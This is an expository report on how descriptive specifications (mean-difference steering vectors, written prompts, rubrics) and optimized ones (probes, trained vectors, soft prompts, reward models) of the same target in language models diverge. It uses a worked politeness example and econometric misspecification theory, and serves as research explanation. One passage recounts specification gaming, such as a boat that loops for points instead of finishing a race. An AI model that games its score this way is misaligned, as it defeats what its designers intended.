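# When Descriptive and Optimized Specifications of the Same Target Diverge

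## Two ways to specify a target

In machine learning, specification is the task of conveying to a system what its designers want it to do. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the stand-in that the designer builds into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system actually does. In their example, a designer wants a robot to move a mug quickly without breaking anything, and approximates this goal with a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalizes slowness.

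Designers using a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one fragment after another, have two ways to get a stand-in. They can describe what they want, in words or with examples, or they can choose a score and have an optimizer search for whatever scores best. The results often differ, sometimes greatly, and it isn't obvious what to conclude when they do.

Suppose an operator wants a model to answer politely. The operator can write that instruction at the top of the model's input. A second option is to collect polite and rude replies, record the model's internal activations as it processes each one, and subtract the average for the rude replies from the average for the polite ones. Adding the difference back into the model during a conversation should push it towards politeness. A third option is to replace the text of the prompt with a row of arbitrary vectors and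 adjust them until polite replies become likely. A fourth is to have people compare pairs of replies, train a scoring model on their choices, and then train the language model to score well.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, built almost exactly the averaged version, in the rude direction. They defined "impolite" as rude, dismissive, condescending or brusque behaviour that leaves the other person feeling unwelcome or foolish. They wrote five pairs of character sketches of a man called Alex, who in one sketch has no patience for niceties and in its partner takes great care with people's feelings. They combined each sketch with 20 situations and had the open model OLMo-3 7B continue the text. A second model scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for rudeness and for coherence, and only those that passed on both counts went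 into the averages. The averages therefore depend on what the writers and the scoring model took rudeness to be.

### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a few dozen layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both add their outputs to the vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the residual stream as the token's input vector plus the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block so far. An activation is the value of an internal vector on a particular input. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every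 possible next token.

The residual stream is a sum, so anyone with access to the model can add a vector to it. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, writes the operation as h + αw, where h is the activation, w is a direction, called a steering vector, and α sets the strength. The value of α means little on its own because activation scales differ greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance per dimension, within a class of examples, was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore set the size of the addition as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at the layer being steered.

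The other tool is gradient descent, which reduces a loss, a number that is large when the result is bad. It works out whether raising or lowering each adjustable number would reduce the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. The researcher can choose to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, or to keep the weights fixed and adjust a single vector.

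A soft prompt is a sequence of input vectors found by gradient descent, and these vectors need not correspond to any words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that reconstructs activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. A reward model learns from human or AI preferences to score responses.

### Describing and optimizing

Researchers have no settled common name for the two routes. In this report, a specification of the target is *descriptive* if someone makes it by averaging examples or writing words, without searching for what scores best. It is *optimized* if gradient descent or another search finds it by improving a loss or a score. People who work on steering already make a similar distinction. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes the mean difference (average activation with the property minus average without it) as "optimization-free", and contrasts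 it with vectors trained so that the steered model prefers a response showing the concept to a neutral one. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), the extra training gives strong control but adds complexity, reduces interpretability and leaves more settings to tune.

Computing a mean difference involves no search, in the sense that nobody tries out candidates to see which one is better at recognizing or producing politeness. The mean is still an optimum in another sense, since it is the spot with the smallest total squared distance to the points being averaged.

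In practice, a descriptive specification can still involve some search. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors to make models acknowledge in their written reasoning that they had noticed a hint planted in the question. They built some vectors by averaging and others by gradient descent. For both, they fitted a classifier at every layer and chose the layer where it did best on test data. The averaged vectors therefore have a descriptive direction, but the choice of layer involved a little optimization.

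Optimizers also differ in their objective. One objective is to separate examples. A probe is a direction fitted to tell from activations whether a property is present. To test for politeness, for example, you multiply the activation by the probe entry by entry and add up the results, and a high total means "polite". One standard choice, the Fisher discriminant, is the direction along which two classes lie far apart relative to the spread within each. That criterion doesn't measure how the model's output changes when the direction is added to it. Sadeghi and Becker point out that a direction can therefore predict a concept well by exploiting variation that merely correlates with it. If the polite replies in the dataset happen to be longer, a probe that detects length will appear to detect politeness reasonably well.

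The other job is to cause an effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives the recipe for a trained steering vector in its plainest form. Freeze the model, start the vector at zero, and adjust it to minimize the next-token loss on the wanted completions. Here the intervention sits inside the loss, because at each step the model runs with the vector added, and the loss depends on what the model would then write. A soft prompt works the same way at the input. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, used 256 vectors, P, to make a model behave like a copy of itself that had gone through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They minimized

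$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t \mid P, x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where x is a question, y is a verified response from the trained copy, |y| is its length in tokens, and p is the frozen model's probability for each token given everything before it. Only P moves. A policy trained on a reward belongs here as well. "Policy" is reinforcement learning's word for the model that acts, and in this case the adjustable numbers are the policy's own weights while the score judges what it wrote.

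| Setting | Descriptive form | Optimized form | Loss or score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | Mean difference between two sets of examples | Probe (separates examples); trained steering vector (causes an effect) | Sorting errors for the probe; next-token loss on wanted completions, or a preference loss, for the trained vector |
| Prompts | Written instruction; worked examples | Soft prompt; prompt found by automatic search | Improbability of the wanted responses; accuracy on held-back examples |
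| Sparse dictionaries | Feature label, a short description of an entry | The learned dictionary entry | Error in rebuilding activations, with few entries active |
| Reward models | Rubric, a written list of weighted criteria | Reward model (separates preferred from rejected); policy trained on it (causes high scores) | Errors in predicting recorded preferences; then the reward itself, maximized |

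### Cases that strain the definitions

Whether a prompt full of examples is a description depends on how the examples were chosen. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of getting a model to name a country's capital. One shows the model several countries paired with their capitals, and the other instructs it to map a country to its capital city. The first is a few-shot prompt, and it is as descriptive as the instruction if someone just writes down some pairs. It is no longer descriptive if someone tries many sets of pairs and keeps the one that works best.

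In this experiment, Davidson and colleagues had a large model write ten candidate instructions at a time, twenty times for each task. They then repeated the process, asking for short instructions, and concentrated on the five that worked best. They did not select the demonstrations this way, although in both conditions they used only prompts that the model answered correctly. On the definitions above, their instructions are lightly optimized and their examples are closer to plain description, which is probably the reverse of what most readers would guess.

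Automatic rewriting takes this further. The procedure in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) starts with an ordinary English prompt and runs it on training examples. A second model then proposes revisions based on the failures, and the procedure selects the revision with the best accuracy on separate validation examples. It repeats this for at most three rounds. The prompt stays in English, but it is still an optimized specification because the procedure selects it by its score.

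*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) explains why prompts found by search are so often gibberish. The usual search minimizes −log P(a|q), the improbability of the answer a given the prompt q, and nothing in that expression favours sensible text. Adding −log P(q), the improbability of the prompt itself as text, pushes the search towards fluent wording. So the wording alone doesn't show whether a courteous English sentence at the top of a model's input is someone's considered statement of what they want or the result of a search with a fluency term.

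Reward models are harder to classify. In an experiment that Rudner and Toner recount, people watched pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A few hundred of these choices were enough to teach the robot to do a backflip. The model that predicts the choices is trained by gradient descent, so it counts as optimized, of the kind fitted to separate examples. But until someone trains a policy on it, it only summarizes the choices people made.

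A faithful summary can still be a bad specification. Rudner and Toner's case is the résumé screener that Amazon developed and trained on the résumés of people it had already hired. It gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". As an account of past hiring that may have been accurate; the target was strong candidates. Training a policy on a score adds a different danger, because the policy goes looking for outputs that nobody had in mind when they set the score up. Their well-known example is a boat in a racing game that earned its points by looping endlessly in a harbour, catching fire as it went, and never finished the race. (The score there was the game's own points, with no learned reward model involved.)

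Sparse dictionaries fit neither way of specifying a target. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a network that is trained to reconstruct the activations it receives, with only a few hidden units active at once. This training uses neither labels for polite text nor scores for the model's replies. If one dictionary entry turns out to be active mostly on polite text, a person or another model reads those texts afterwards and labels the entry "polite replies". In the other settings, both specifications start from the target. Here the description is a guess about something the optimizer had already found, and a mismatch between the two needs to be read with that in mind.

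### What can differ

The averaged vector for politeness and the trained one might differ in their parameters, the numbers that make them up. The usual way to compare vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Nguyen and colleagues found that their trained vectors were nearly at right angles to their averaged ones in all three models they studied, with cosines of at most 0.04 in magnitude, hardly more than random directions would give. The two kinds of vector still had similar effects on behaviour.

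That result needs a caveat because the angles come from GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which even in the largest model the averaged vector raised the rate of admitting the hint by only six percentage points. When two vectors both do very little, it is easy to conclude wrongly that they do the same thing. The better evidence for a shared effect comes from another question set, MMLU, where all four construction methods raised the rate in that model by 24 to 28 points. Vectors built from different descriptions of the same target can also point in quite different directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted an "evil" vector from character descriptions, from dialogues and from stories. All three vectors made the model more evil, but their pairwise cosines were below 0.5.

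Comparing parameters is almost useless for prompts. One way to try it is to replace each vector of a soft prompt with the nearest real word. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) reviews attempts at this and reports that the words are often misleading and sometimes contradict the task. Zhang and colleagues observed one reason, which is that 84% to 100% of their vectors were still closest to the word they started from, even though the vectors had moved far from it in five of six models.

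A second possibility is a difference in behaviour on the examples, which here include new inputs of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues measured how far a model's next-token predictions were from those of its reinforcement-trained copy on 100 held-out mathematics questions. The soft prompt closed 86.8% of the distance. It seemed to work mainly by making the model check its intermediate results, so they also tried telling the model in words to check and verify its work, which closed at most 2.1%. The researchers wrote these instructions to paraphrase what the vectors appeared to do. A better paraphrase might close more of the distance, but it would need to close far more to match the soft prompt.

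Specifications can also agree on the examples and differ elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues placed four soft prompts in a row, one each for mathematics, code, science and instruction following, and compared them with a method that retrains the model's weights to imitate all four experts. Both are optimized specifications of the same target. Their average scores over the four domains were nearly equal, at 67.83 and 67.79, but on six benchmarks outside those domains the soft prompts averaged 56.6 and the retrained model 53.5. On one of the six, a test of using software tools, the soft prompts scored 55.6 and the retrained model 49.4. English prompts found by search carry the same risk. *p1* (2026), a paper on prompt optimization, notes from earlier work that they can capture reusable behaviour or overfit to a narrow task.

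Finally, two specifications can produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. Davidson and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much each one helped the model answer correctly when they inserted its typical activity into an uninformative prompt. They did this once for demonstrations and once for instructions, and took the top 20 heads each time. The two lists shared seven heads in the two 3-billion-parameter Llama models and only four in the two 8-billion-parameter ones. Some of the difference between the lists could come from the method, since the uninformative prompts used shuffled answers in one case and irrelevant text in the other.

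A difference in mechanism can also affect behaviour. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that popular steering methods do not reproduce what a prompt does inside the model. It also reports that varying the steering strength from token to token brings the internal effect closer to the prompt's and steers the model better. Prompting still worked best for more complex instructions.

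## A worked example with an average, a classifier and a trained direction

An averaged vector, a classifier and a trained vector can point in three different directions even when activations have only two coordinates, x and y. In this example, polite replies average one unit higher than rude ones on x and the same on y. Long replies are high on both coordinates, but polite and rude replies have the same average length. So x reflects politeness plus noise from length, while y reflects only noise, most of which it shares with x. Real activations have thousands of coordinates and are never this simple, but the same formulas apply.

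In symbols,

$$\Delta\mu = (1, 0), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Δμ is the mean difference. Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how replies of the same kind vary. The 1s on its diagonal are the variances of x and y, and 0.8 is their covariance, which is positive because x and y tend to rise and fall together. Suppose both classes follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with this covariance.

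### Detecting politeness

A probe that uses the mean difference scores each reply by x alone. The class averages are 1 apart, and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1. A common measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that a random polite reply scores higher than a random rude one. When the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the gap between the averages in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Here d′ is 1, so the AUROC is 0.76.

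Scoring each reply by x − by, which gives y a negative weight, does better. The class averages stay 1 apart for any b, because y has the same average in both classes. The variance within a class is 1 − 1.6b + b², which is lowest at b = 0.8, where it equals 0.36. The standard deviation is then 0.6, d′ is 1.67, and the AUROC rises to 0.88. Subtracting 0.8y helps because it removes the part of x that length predicts, which is noise. A high y suggests a long reply, and a long reply would be high on x even if it were rude.

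The direction (1, −0.8) is the Fisher discriminant. The general formula for it is Σ⁻¹Δμ, and it gives the same answer:

$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The factor in front changes the length but not the direction. The cosine between the discriminant and the mean difference is 1/√1.64, or 0.78, which is an angle of about 39°. Sadeghi and Becker point out that no other score, linear or not, can have a higher AUROC than the discriminant when the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance.

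Statisticians call a variable like y a suppressor because it improves the prediction despite having no relation to the label. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the general two-coordinate case. If the noise in x and y has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best weights are proportional to (1, −cs₁/s₂). They then derived the output of popular methods for explaining a classifier's decisions and found that most assign importance to the suppressor. In our example, length gets a weight of −0.8 even though it doesn't predict politeness on its own. This differs from the probe that detects length because the polite replies in its dataset happen to be longer.

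### Changing behaviour

The later layers of the model turn the activation into a reply. Suppose a judge scores how polite that reply is, and the score rises by 0.6 for each unit added to x and by 0.8 for each unit added to y. These two rates form the gradient, g = (0.6, 0.8). Adding a vector p to the activation changes the score by g·p, and among all vectors of length 1 the change is largest when p points along g. An optimizer that trains a vector of length 1 to raise the score will therefore end up at g. (Real layers are nonlinear, so the best vector for a real model won't be a single gradient, but over a small push the approximation is reasonable.)

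| Direction | At unit length | Gap left between class averages after the best push | AUROC as a probe | Change in score per unit push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Fisher discriminant | (0.78, −0.62) | 0.62 | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| Trained direction | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Each direction is best in exactly one column. The mean difference describes how the classes differ, and moving the average rude reply far enough along it gives exactly the average polite one. The discriminant is best for detecting politeness, and g is best for changing the behaviour. All three calculations are correct, and more data wouldn't bring the directions closer together.

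The discriminant does worst at steering because of the same negative weight that makes it the best probe. A unit push along it raises x by 0.78, which adds 0.47 to the score, and lowers y by 0.62, which subtracts 0.50. The score falls by 0.03 overall, so pushing harder makes the reply slightly ruder.

This result depends on g. If the gradient were (0.8, −0.6) instead, a unit push along the discriminant would gain nearly 1.00 and one along the mean difference only 0.80, even though the polite and rude replies would be the same. We can't tell from the examples alone which vector to add, because the effect of adding it depends on later layers.

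y can affect the score even though polite and rude replies don't differ on it. The data only show how two sets of existing texts differ, and an intervention can move the activation in ways that those texts never did. The model may write more considerate replies when it is pushed to write longer ones. Or the judge may just give higher scores to long replies, in which case g is the best direction for raising a flawed score.

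### When the directions agree

The mean difference and the discriminant coincide whenever the noise along Δμ is uncorrelated with the noise at right angles to it. This holds if Σ is spherical, meaning that the noise has the same variance in every direction. Σ⁻¹ then multiplies every vector by the same number, which leaves its direction unchanged. In the example, a covariance of zero instead of 0.8 would be enough. The discriminant would then be (1, 0) even if y were ten times noisier than x, because a probe couldn't use y to predict the noise in x.

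*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) illustrates how the direction between two class averages can differ from a classifier's direction, which is perpendicular to its boundary. Two clouds of points, one for each class, sit side by side with a vertical boundary between them. If a second feature lies at a slant to the direction from one cloud to the other, the whole picture shears like a pushed stack of cards. The boundary tilts, so the line perpendicular to it no longer points from one cloud to the other.

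According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the mean difference stays strongly aligned with the discriminant even when the covariance is only roughly spherical. The condition is that the covariance, after adding a little extra variance in every direction, has a bounded condition number, which is the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. The strength of the guaranteed alignment depends heavily on the size of the bound. In the example, the variance is 1.8 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1), so the condition number is 9. Kantorovich's inequality, a standard result, then guarantees a cosine of at least 0.6 between the mean difference and the discriminant, and the actual value is 0.78. For a condition number of 10,000, it guarantees only 0.02.

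The trained direction coincides with the mean difference when g points along Δμ, so that the score depends on x and not on y. Sadeghi and Becker use this case to predict that, if behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ, a unit push in any direction has an effect proportional to that direction's cosine with Δμ. The discriminant would then have 78% of the mean difference's effect. (Their full formula also accounts for how hard each direction can be pushed before it disturbs the model's predictions on unrelated text.) All three directions coincide only if the noise condition, which concerns the examples, and the unrelated gradient condition, which concerns the layers above, both hold.

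### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists were the first to encounter the gap between the average and the classifier, when they trained classifiers to tell from brain recordings what a person was doing. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that a channel (an electrode, or a small volume in a brain scan) can have a large weight without picking up the relevant activity. In one of their examples, the best classifier gives a channel with no information twice the weight of the channel that has all of it. They ask the reader to imagine a surgeon who decides where to cut on the basis of such weights.

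They distinguish two kinds of vector. A filter is a set of weights for extracting a signal from the data. A pattern describes how strongly the signal shows up in each channel. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress the noise at once, and its weights mix the two jobs in a way that nobody can untangle by looking at them. To get from a filter w to its pattern a, multiply by the covariance of the data:

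$$a \propto \Sigma w, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The result points along (1, 0), the mean difference. Haufe and colleagues use the covariance of the pooled data, which also includes the gap between the classes. With equal numbers of polite and rude replies, that gives (0.61, 0), the same direction. The multiplication computes each coordinate's covariance with the score x − 0.8y. The score rises and falls with x but is uncorrelated with y, because subtracting 0.8y removes the part of x that y could predict.

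Anyone who knows Σ can convert the average into the classifier or the classifier into the average, so the two aren't really rival accounts of politeness. Marks and Tegmark (2023) use this conversion in *The Geometry of Truth*, in their probe for true and false statements. Their basic direction is the mean difference, and they apply a covariance correction when the data to be classified come from the same distribution as the data used for the estimate. The trained direction depends on g, which describes what later layers do and can't be derived from Σ alone, because Σ describes the replies.

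A pattern can also mislead when two features occur together. If the polite replies in the dataset were also longer, and the extra length added 0.5 to both coordinates, the mean difference would become (1.5, 0.5). Steering with it would then push towards longer replies as well as politer ones. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of vector can separate signals that occur together.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction to concept activation vectors, which are directions inside an image classifier meant to represent a concept, such as a sticking plaster in a photograph of skin. Researchers usually take such a vector from the weights of a linear classifier, which makes it a filter. Pahde and colleagues tested the alternative in two dimensions, using artificial activations with the concept along the horizontal axis, (1, 0), plus random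 noise.

In one test they stretched the horizontal axis by a factor of up to 1,000. The pattern stretched with it, as it should. The classifier's horizontal weight shrank by the same factor, since a coordinate with large values needs only a small weight, and any stray weight on the vertical axis then took over. In another test they added noise along a slanted line and rotated the line through an angle τ. The pattern stayed at (1, 0), and the filter swung round to avoid the noise. For a horizontal weight of 1, the best vertical weight has the size

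$$\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}$$

where σ² is the variance of the background noise. At 45° with σ² = 0.125 this is exactly 0.8, and their toy becomes the politeness example on a smaller scale. At 0° and 90° it is zero, because noise along either axis doesn't link the two coordinates.

They then showed that the tilt can lead to a wrong conclusion. They set up a linear model with weights (1, −1) and a concept that lies along (1, 1), at right angles to the weights, so the model's output doesn't depend on the concept. A sensitivity test with the pattern correctly gave zero at every noise angle. With the filter, the measured sensitivity changed with the noise angle, so a researcher could have wrongly reported that the concept raised the model's output or lowered it.

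Pahde and colleagues compared patterns and filters in real image classifiers with artificially inserted concepts. The patterns lined up better with the true concept direction at every layer, while the filters better separated pictures with the concept from those without it. The alignment result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because they measured the true direction by comparing a picture's activations with and without the concept, which is very close to what a mean difference estimates. They still recommend filters for applications that need to decide whether a concept is present.

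### Between the classifier and the average

A single formula connects the two vectors:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. Adding λI treats the data as if every direction had some extra, independent noise. At λ = 0 the formula gives the discriminant. As λ grows, the added noise outweighs the real covariance, and the direction approaches the mean difference. In the example, the direction is (1, −0.8/(1 + λ)).

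| λ | Direction before scaling | AUROC as a probe | Change in score per unit push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.80) | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| 1 | (1, −0.40) | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| No limit | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Going down the table, detection gets steadily worse and steering gets steadily better. At λ = 1, which is the average variance per coordinate here, the formula gives equal weight to the real covariance and to a spherical one. No value of λ produces the trained direction, because the weight on y never rises above zero and in g it is 0.8. Someone who tuned λ for the best steering would stop at the mean difference, with steering of 0.60, and might never learn that 1.00 was possible.

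In practice people use λ because they have to estimate Σ from limited data. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain what goes wrong without it. They consider ridge regression, which fits a linear prediction while penalizing large weights and produces this same family of directions when the target is a two-way label. For each independent direction of variation in the data, the fitted weight is

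$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where n is the number of examples and λ is now the size of the penalty. Take a direction that has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample its covariance with the target won't be exactly zero, and without the penalty its weight typically comes to about 1/(σ√n) for a target with standard deviation 1, where σ is the direction's own standard deviation. With 10,000 examples and a σ of 0.01 that is about 1. With a σ of 0.001 it is about 10. The quietest directions therefore get the largest accidental weights, and there are a lot of quiet directions in a space of several thousand dimensions. The penalty stops this by keeping the divisor from falling below λ/n.

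Emneby and colleagues also trained directions by gradient descent on the results of interventions, so these directions are the counterpart of g. In a toy transformer, the angle to the trained solution was 89.8° for the unpenalized probe and 28.9° for the best ridge probe. However, they chose the ridge penalty by how well interventions worked, so the ridge probe was also partly optimized for intervention results.

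When there are fewer examples than dimensions, which is common, Σ has no inverse and the λ = 0 end of the family is no longer the Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker show that as λ approaches 0, the formula instead approaches the part of Δμ lying in directions along which no example differed from its class average. Those directions look free of noise only because the sample was too small to show any.

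Regularization also makes the conversion from filters to patterns inaccurate. At very large λ, the probe is already the mean difference. Multiplying it by Σ gives (1, 0.8), which makes y look almost as relevant as x. Haufe and colleagues describe the result as the class-mean difference "smoothed" by the covariance.

### The argument for the mean of differences

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, make a theoretical case for averaging. They start with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that doesn't, with activations h₊ and h₋. In the ideal case every pair differs by the same vector:

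$$h_+ = h_- + v^*$$

Averaging the differences then recovers both the direction and magnitude of v* exactly, but a classifier trained on the same activations may not. Suppose each polite reply in the example has a rude partner exactly one unit lower on x and equal on y. The noise from length cancels within each pair, so the average is (1, 0) with no error, but the Fisher discriminant of the two groups is still (1, −0.8). Im and Li note that the first step of gradient descent on a standard classifier, starting from zero, points along the mean difference. Later steps can lead away from it.

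Their theorem drops the ideal case. For any distribution of pairs with finite averages, they look for the vector v that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_+ - h_- - v\|^2$$

the average squared distance between where the push takes a rude reply and where its polite partner is. The derivative with respect to v is 2v − 2E(h₊ − h₋), and setting it to zero gives the mean of the differences. So the constant shift isn't an assumption of the theorem. It only guarantees that the smallest possible error is zero.

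The theorem is correct, but it uses "optimal" in a narrow sense. The loss measures only the distance between activations, not the effect on the model's output. In the example, the optimum is (1, 0), which raises the politeness score by 0.60. The vector 0.6g, or (0.36, 0.48), raises the score by the same amount and is 40% shorter. Which vector is better depends on whether the target is to imitate the activations of polite replies or to raise the score with the shortest vector, and the theorem assumes the former.

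Now suppose that the shift is not constant, and that half of the pairs differ by (1, 1) and the other half by (1, −1). The mean difference is still (1, 0), but no pair differs by that vector, and every pushed reply is now a distance of 1 from its polite partner. The partner's score is 1.4 higher in half of the pairs and 0.2 lower in the other half, while the push always adds 0.6. Since 0.6 is the mean of 1.4 and −0.2, the push produces the right average change, as it would for any score that is linear in the activation. This stops being true when there is a threshold. If a reply comes across as polite only when its score has risen by at least 1, half of the partners come across as polite and none of the pushed replies do.

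Im and Li acknowledge that minimizing the average error doesn't guarantee good results on every example. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering vectors are more reliable when the positive and negative activations form well-separated clusters. This held whether the separation was measured along the mean difference, a Fisher discriminant or a logistic classifier, so a practitioner could anticipate problems by checking the separation before steering.

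The argument has another gap, even when the shift is constant. The loss only covers pushes that start from a rude reply. If the reply was already going to be polite, the same push carries it one unit past the polite average, where the theorem doesn't apply. Im and Li tested this in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using multiple-choice questions on seven behaviours, such as accepting correction or seeking wealth. They looked only at questions where the unsteered model already favoured the answer showing the behaviour. Adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. Adding a classifier's direction raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. Part of that contrast may come from the size of the push, since the classifier vectors in their illustrations were much shorter. Across all the test questions, the mean difference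 still did better, because it gained so much on those where the model had not favoured the answer showing the behaviour.

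## When disagreement is evidence of misspecification

In the politeness example, three correct calculations produced three directions, so a gap between two specifications can't by itself prove that someone made a mistake. It can still be good evidence of misspecification, meaning a false assumption in the link between the data or words someone uses and the target they have in mind. The argument runs as follows:

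1. Both procedures aim at the same target.
2. If their assumptions are true, only one answer is possible, and both procedures converge on it as the data grow.
3. The two results differ by more than sampling error.

So at least one assumption is false. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise, and there is often a good reason to do so.

Suppose two people estimate the centre of a distribution, one with the mean and the other with the median. If the distribution is symmetric, they will agree up to noise. If it is lognormal, as incomes roughly are, the logarithm of the variable follows a bell curve. When that curve has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the median is 1 and the mean is e^{1/2}, or about 1.65, and more data won't close the gap.

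The false assumption was that the data were symmetric. Without symmetry, "the centre" can mean different things. The mean minimizes the average squared distance to the data, while the median minimizes the average absolute distance. A finance ministry needs the mean to predict total income, but someone describing a typical household needs the median.

### What a wrong model estimates

The estimand of a procedure is the value it would converge on with unlimited data, whether or not that value is the target. Economists have worked out much of the theory of estimands because they routinely fit models they know are wrong.

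White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied the standard way of fitting a probability model, which is to choose the parameters that make the observed data most probable. White showed that the estimate still has a well-defined limit when the model is wrong, though the limit may not be the quantity the researcher wanted. It is the parameter value θ that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

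$$\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\log f(X) - \log p_\theta(X)\right]$$

where f is the true distribution and p_θ is the model's. Economists call this limit a pseudo-true value. If you fit a bell curve to the lognormal data, its centre converges to 1.65. If you fit a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak, its centre converges to 1. Both models are wrong, and each has its own best approximation to the truth.

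Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* uses a straight line fitted to a curve to show how misspecification differs from overfitting. If the curve is y = x², the best line has a slope of 1 when x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 when x is spread evenly between 1 and 2. The slopes differ because the best line depends on where the data lie, not because of noise, and it isn't clear what "the true slope" would mean.

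*The purpose of an estimator is what it does* (Andrews, Chen and Tecchio, 2026) concludes that under misspecification, different estimators have different estimands. It compares ordinary least squares, which weights every observation equally, with weighted least squares, which weights some more than others. The weights affect only the precision of the slope if the relationship is a straight line, but they change the slope being estimated if it is a curve. For y = x² between 0 and 2, equal weights give a slope of 2, while putting all the weight on the upper half gives a slope of 3.

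Many economists seem to accept this in practice. Andrews and his co-authors found 22 papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2020 to 2024 that used the method they were studying to fit models with more conditions than unknowns. Fourteen of them reported no results using the weights that would give the most precise estimates if the model were correct. Some researchers chose weights by hand to suit their question, such as by giving more weight to large trade flows in a model of world trade. Different weights would have given a different answer, and neither choice would have been a mistake.

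### Measuring the gap

Disagreement is possible only if there is more than one way to get the answer. A model is over-identified when it implies more conditions than it has unknowns. For example, the centre of a symmetric distribution is one unknown with two conditions: deviations from it must average zero, and half the observations must lie below it. Some number always satisfies either condition alone, so using only one would not reveal that the distribution was skewed.

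Hausman (1976), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, turned such comparisons into a test. It needs one estimator that is as precise as possible if the assumptions are true but biased if they fail, and a second that is less precise but survives the failure. If the assumptions are true, the gap between them should be zero on average. Its variance is also simple:

$$V(\text{gap}) = V(\text{robust estimate}) - V(\text{efficient estimate})$$

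The variance of the difference between two estimates normally depends on their covariance. Here the efficient estimate must be uncorrelated with the difference. Otherwise, you could use the difference to cancel some of the efficient estimate's error and get a more precise estimate, which is impossible.

The mean and median illustrate the formula. For a bell curve, the mean is the efficient estimate, and in large samples the median's variance is π/2, or 1.57, times as large. Suppose a researcher wrongly assumes a bell curve and draws 100 observations that happen to have the lognormal's exact mean, median and standard deviation (2.16). Hausman's formula gives the gap between the mean and median a standard error of 0.16, so the gap of 0.65 is about four standard errors. Adding the two variances would have given a standard error of 0.35, making the gap only about 1.9 standard errors.

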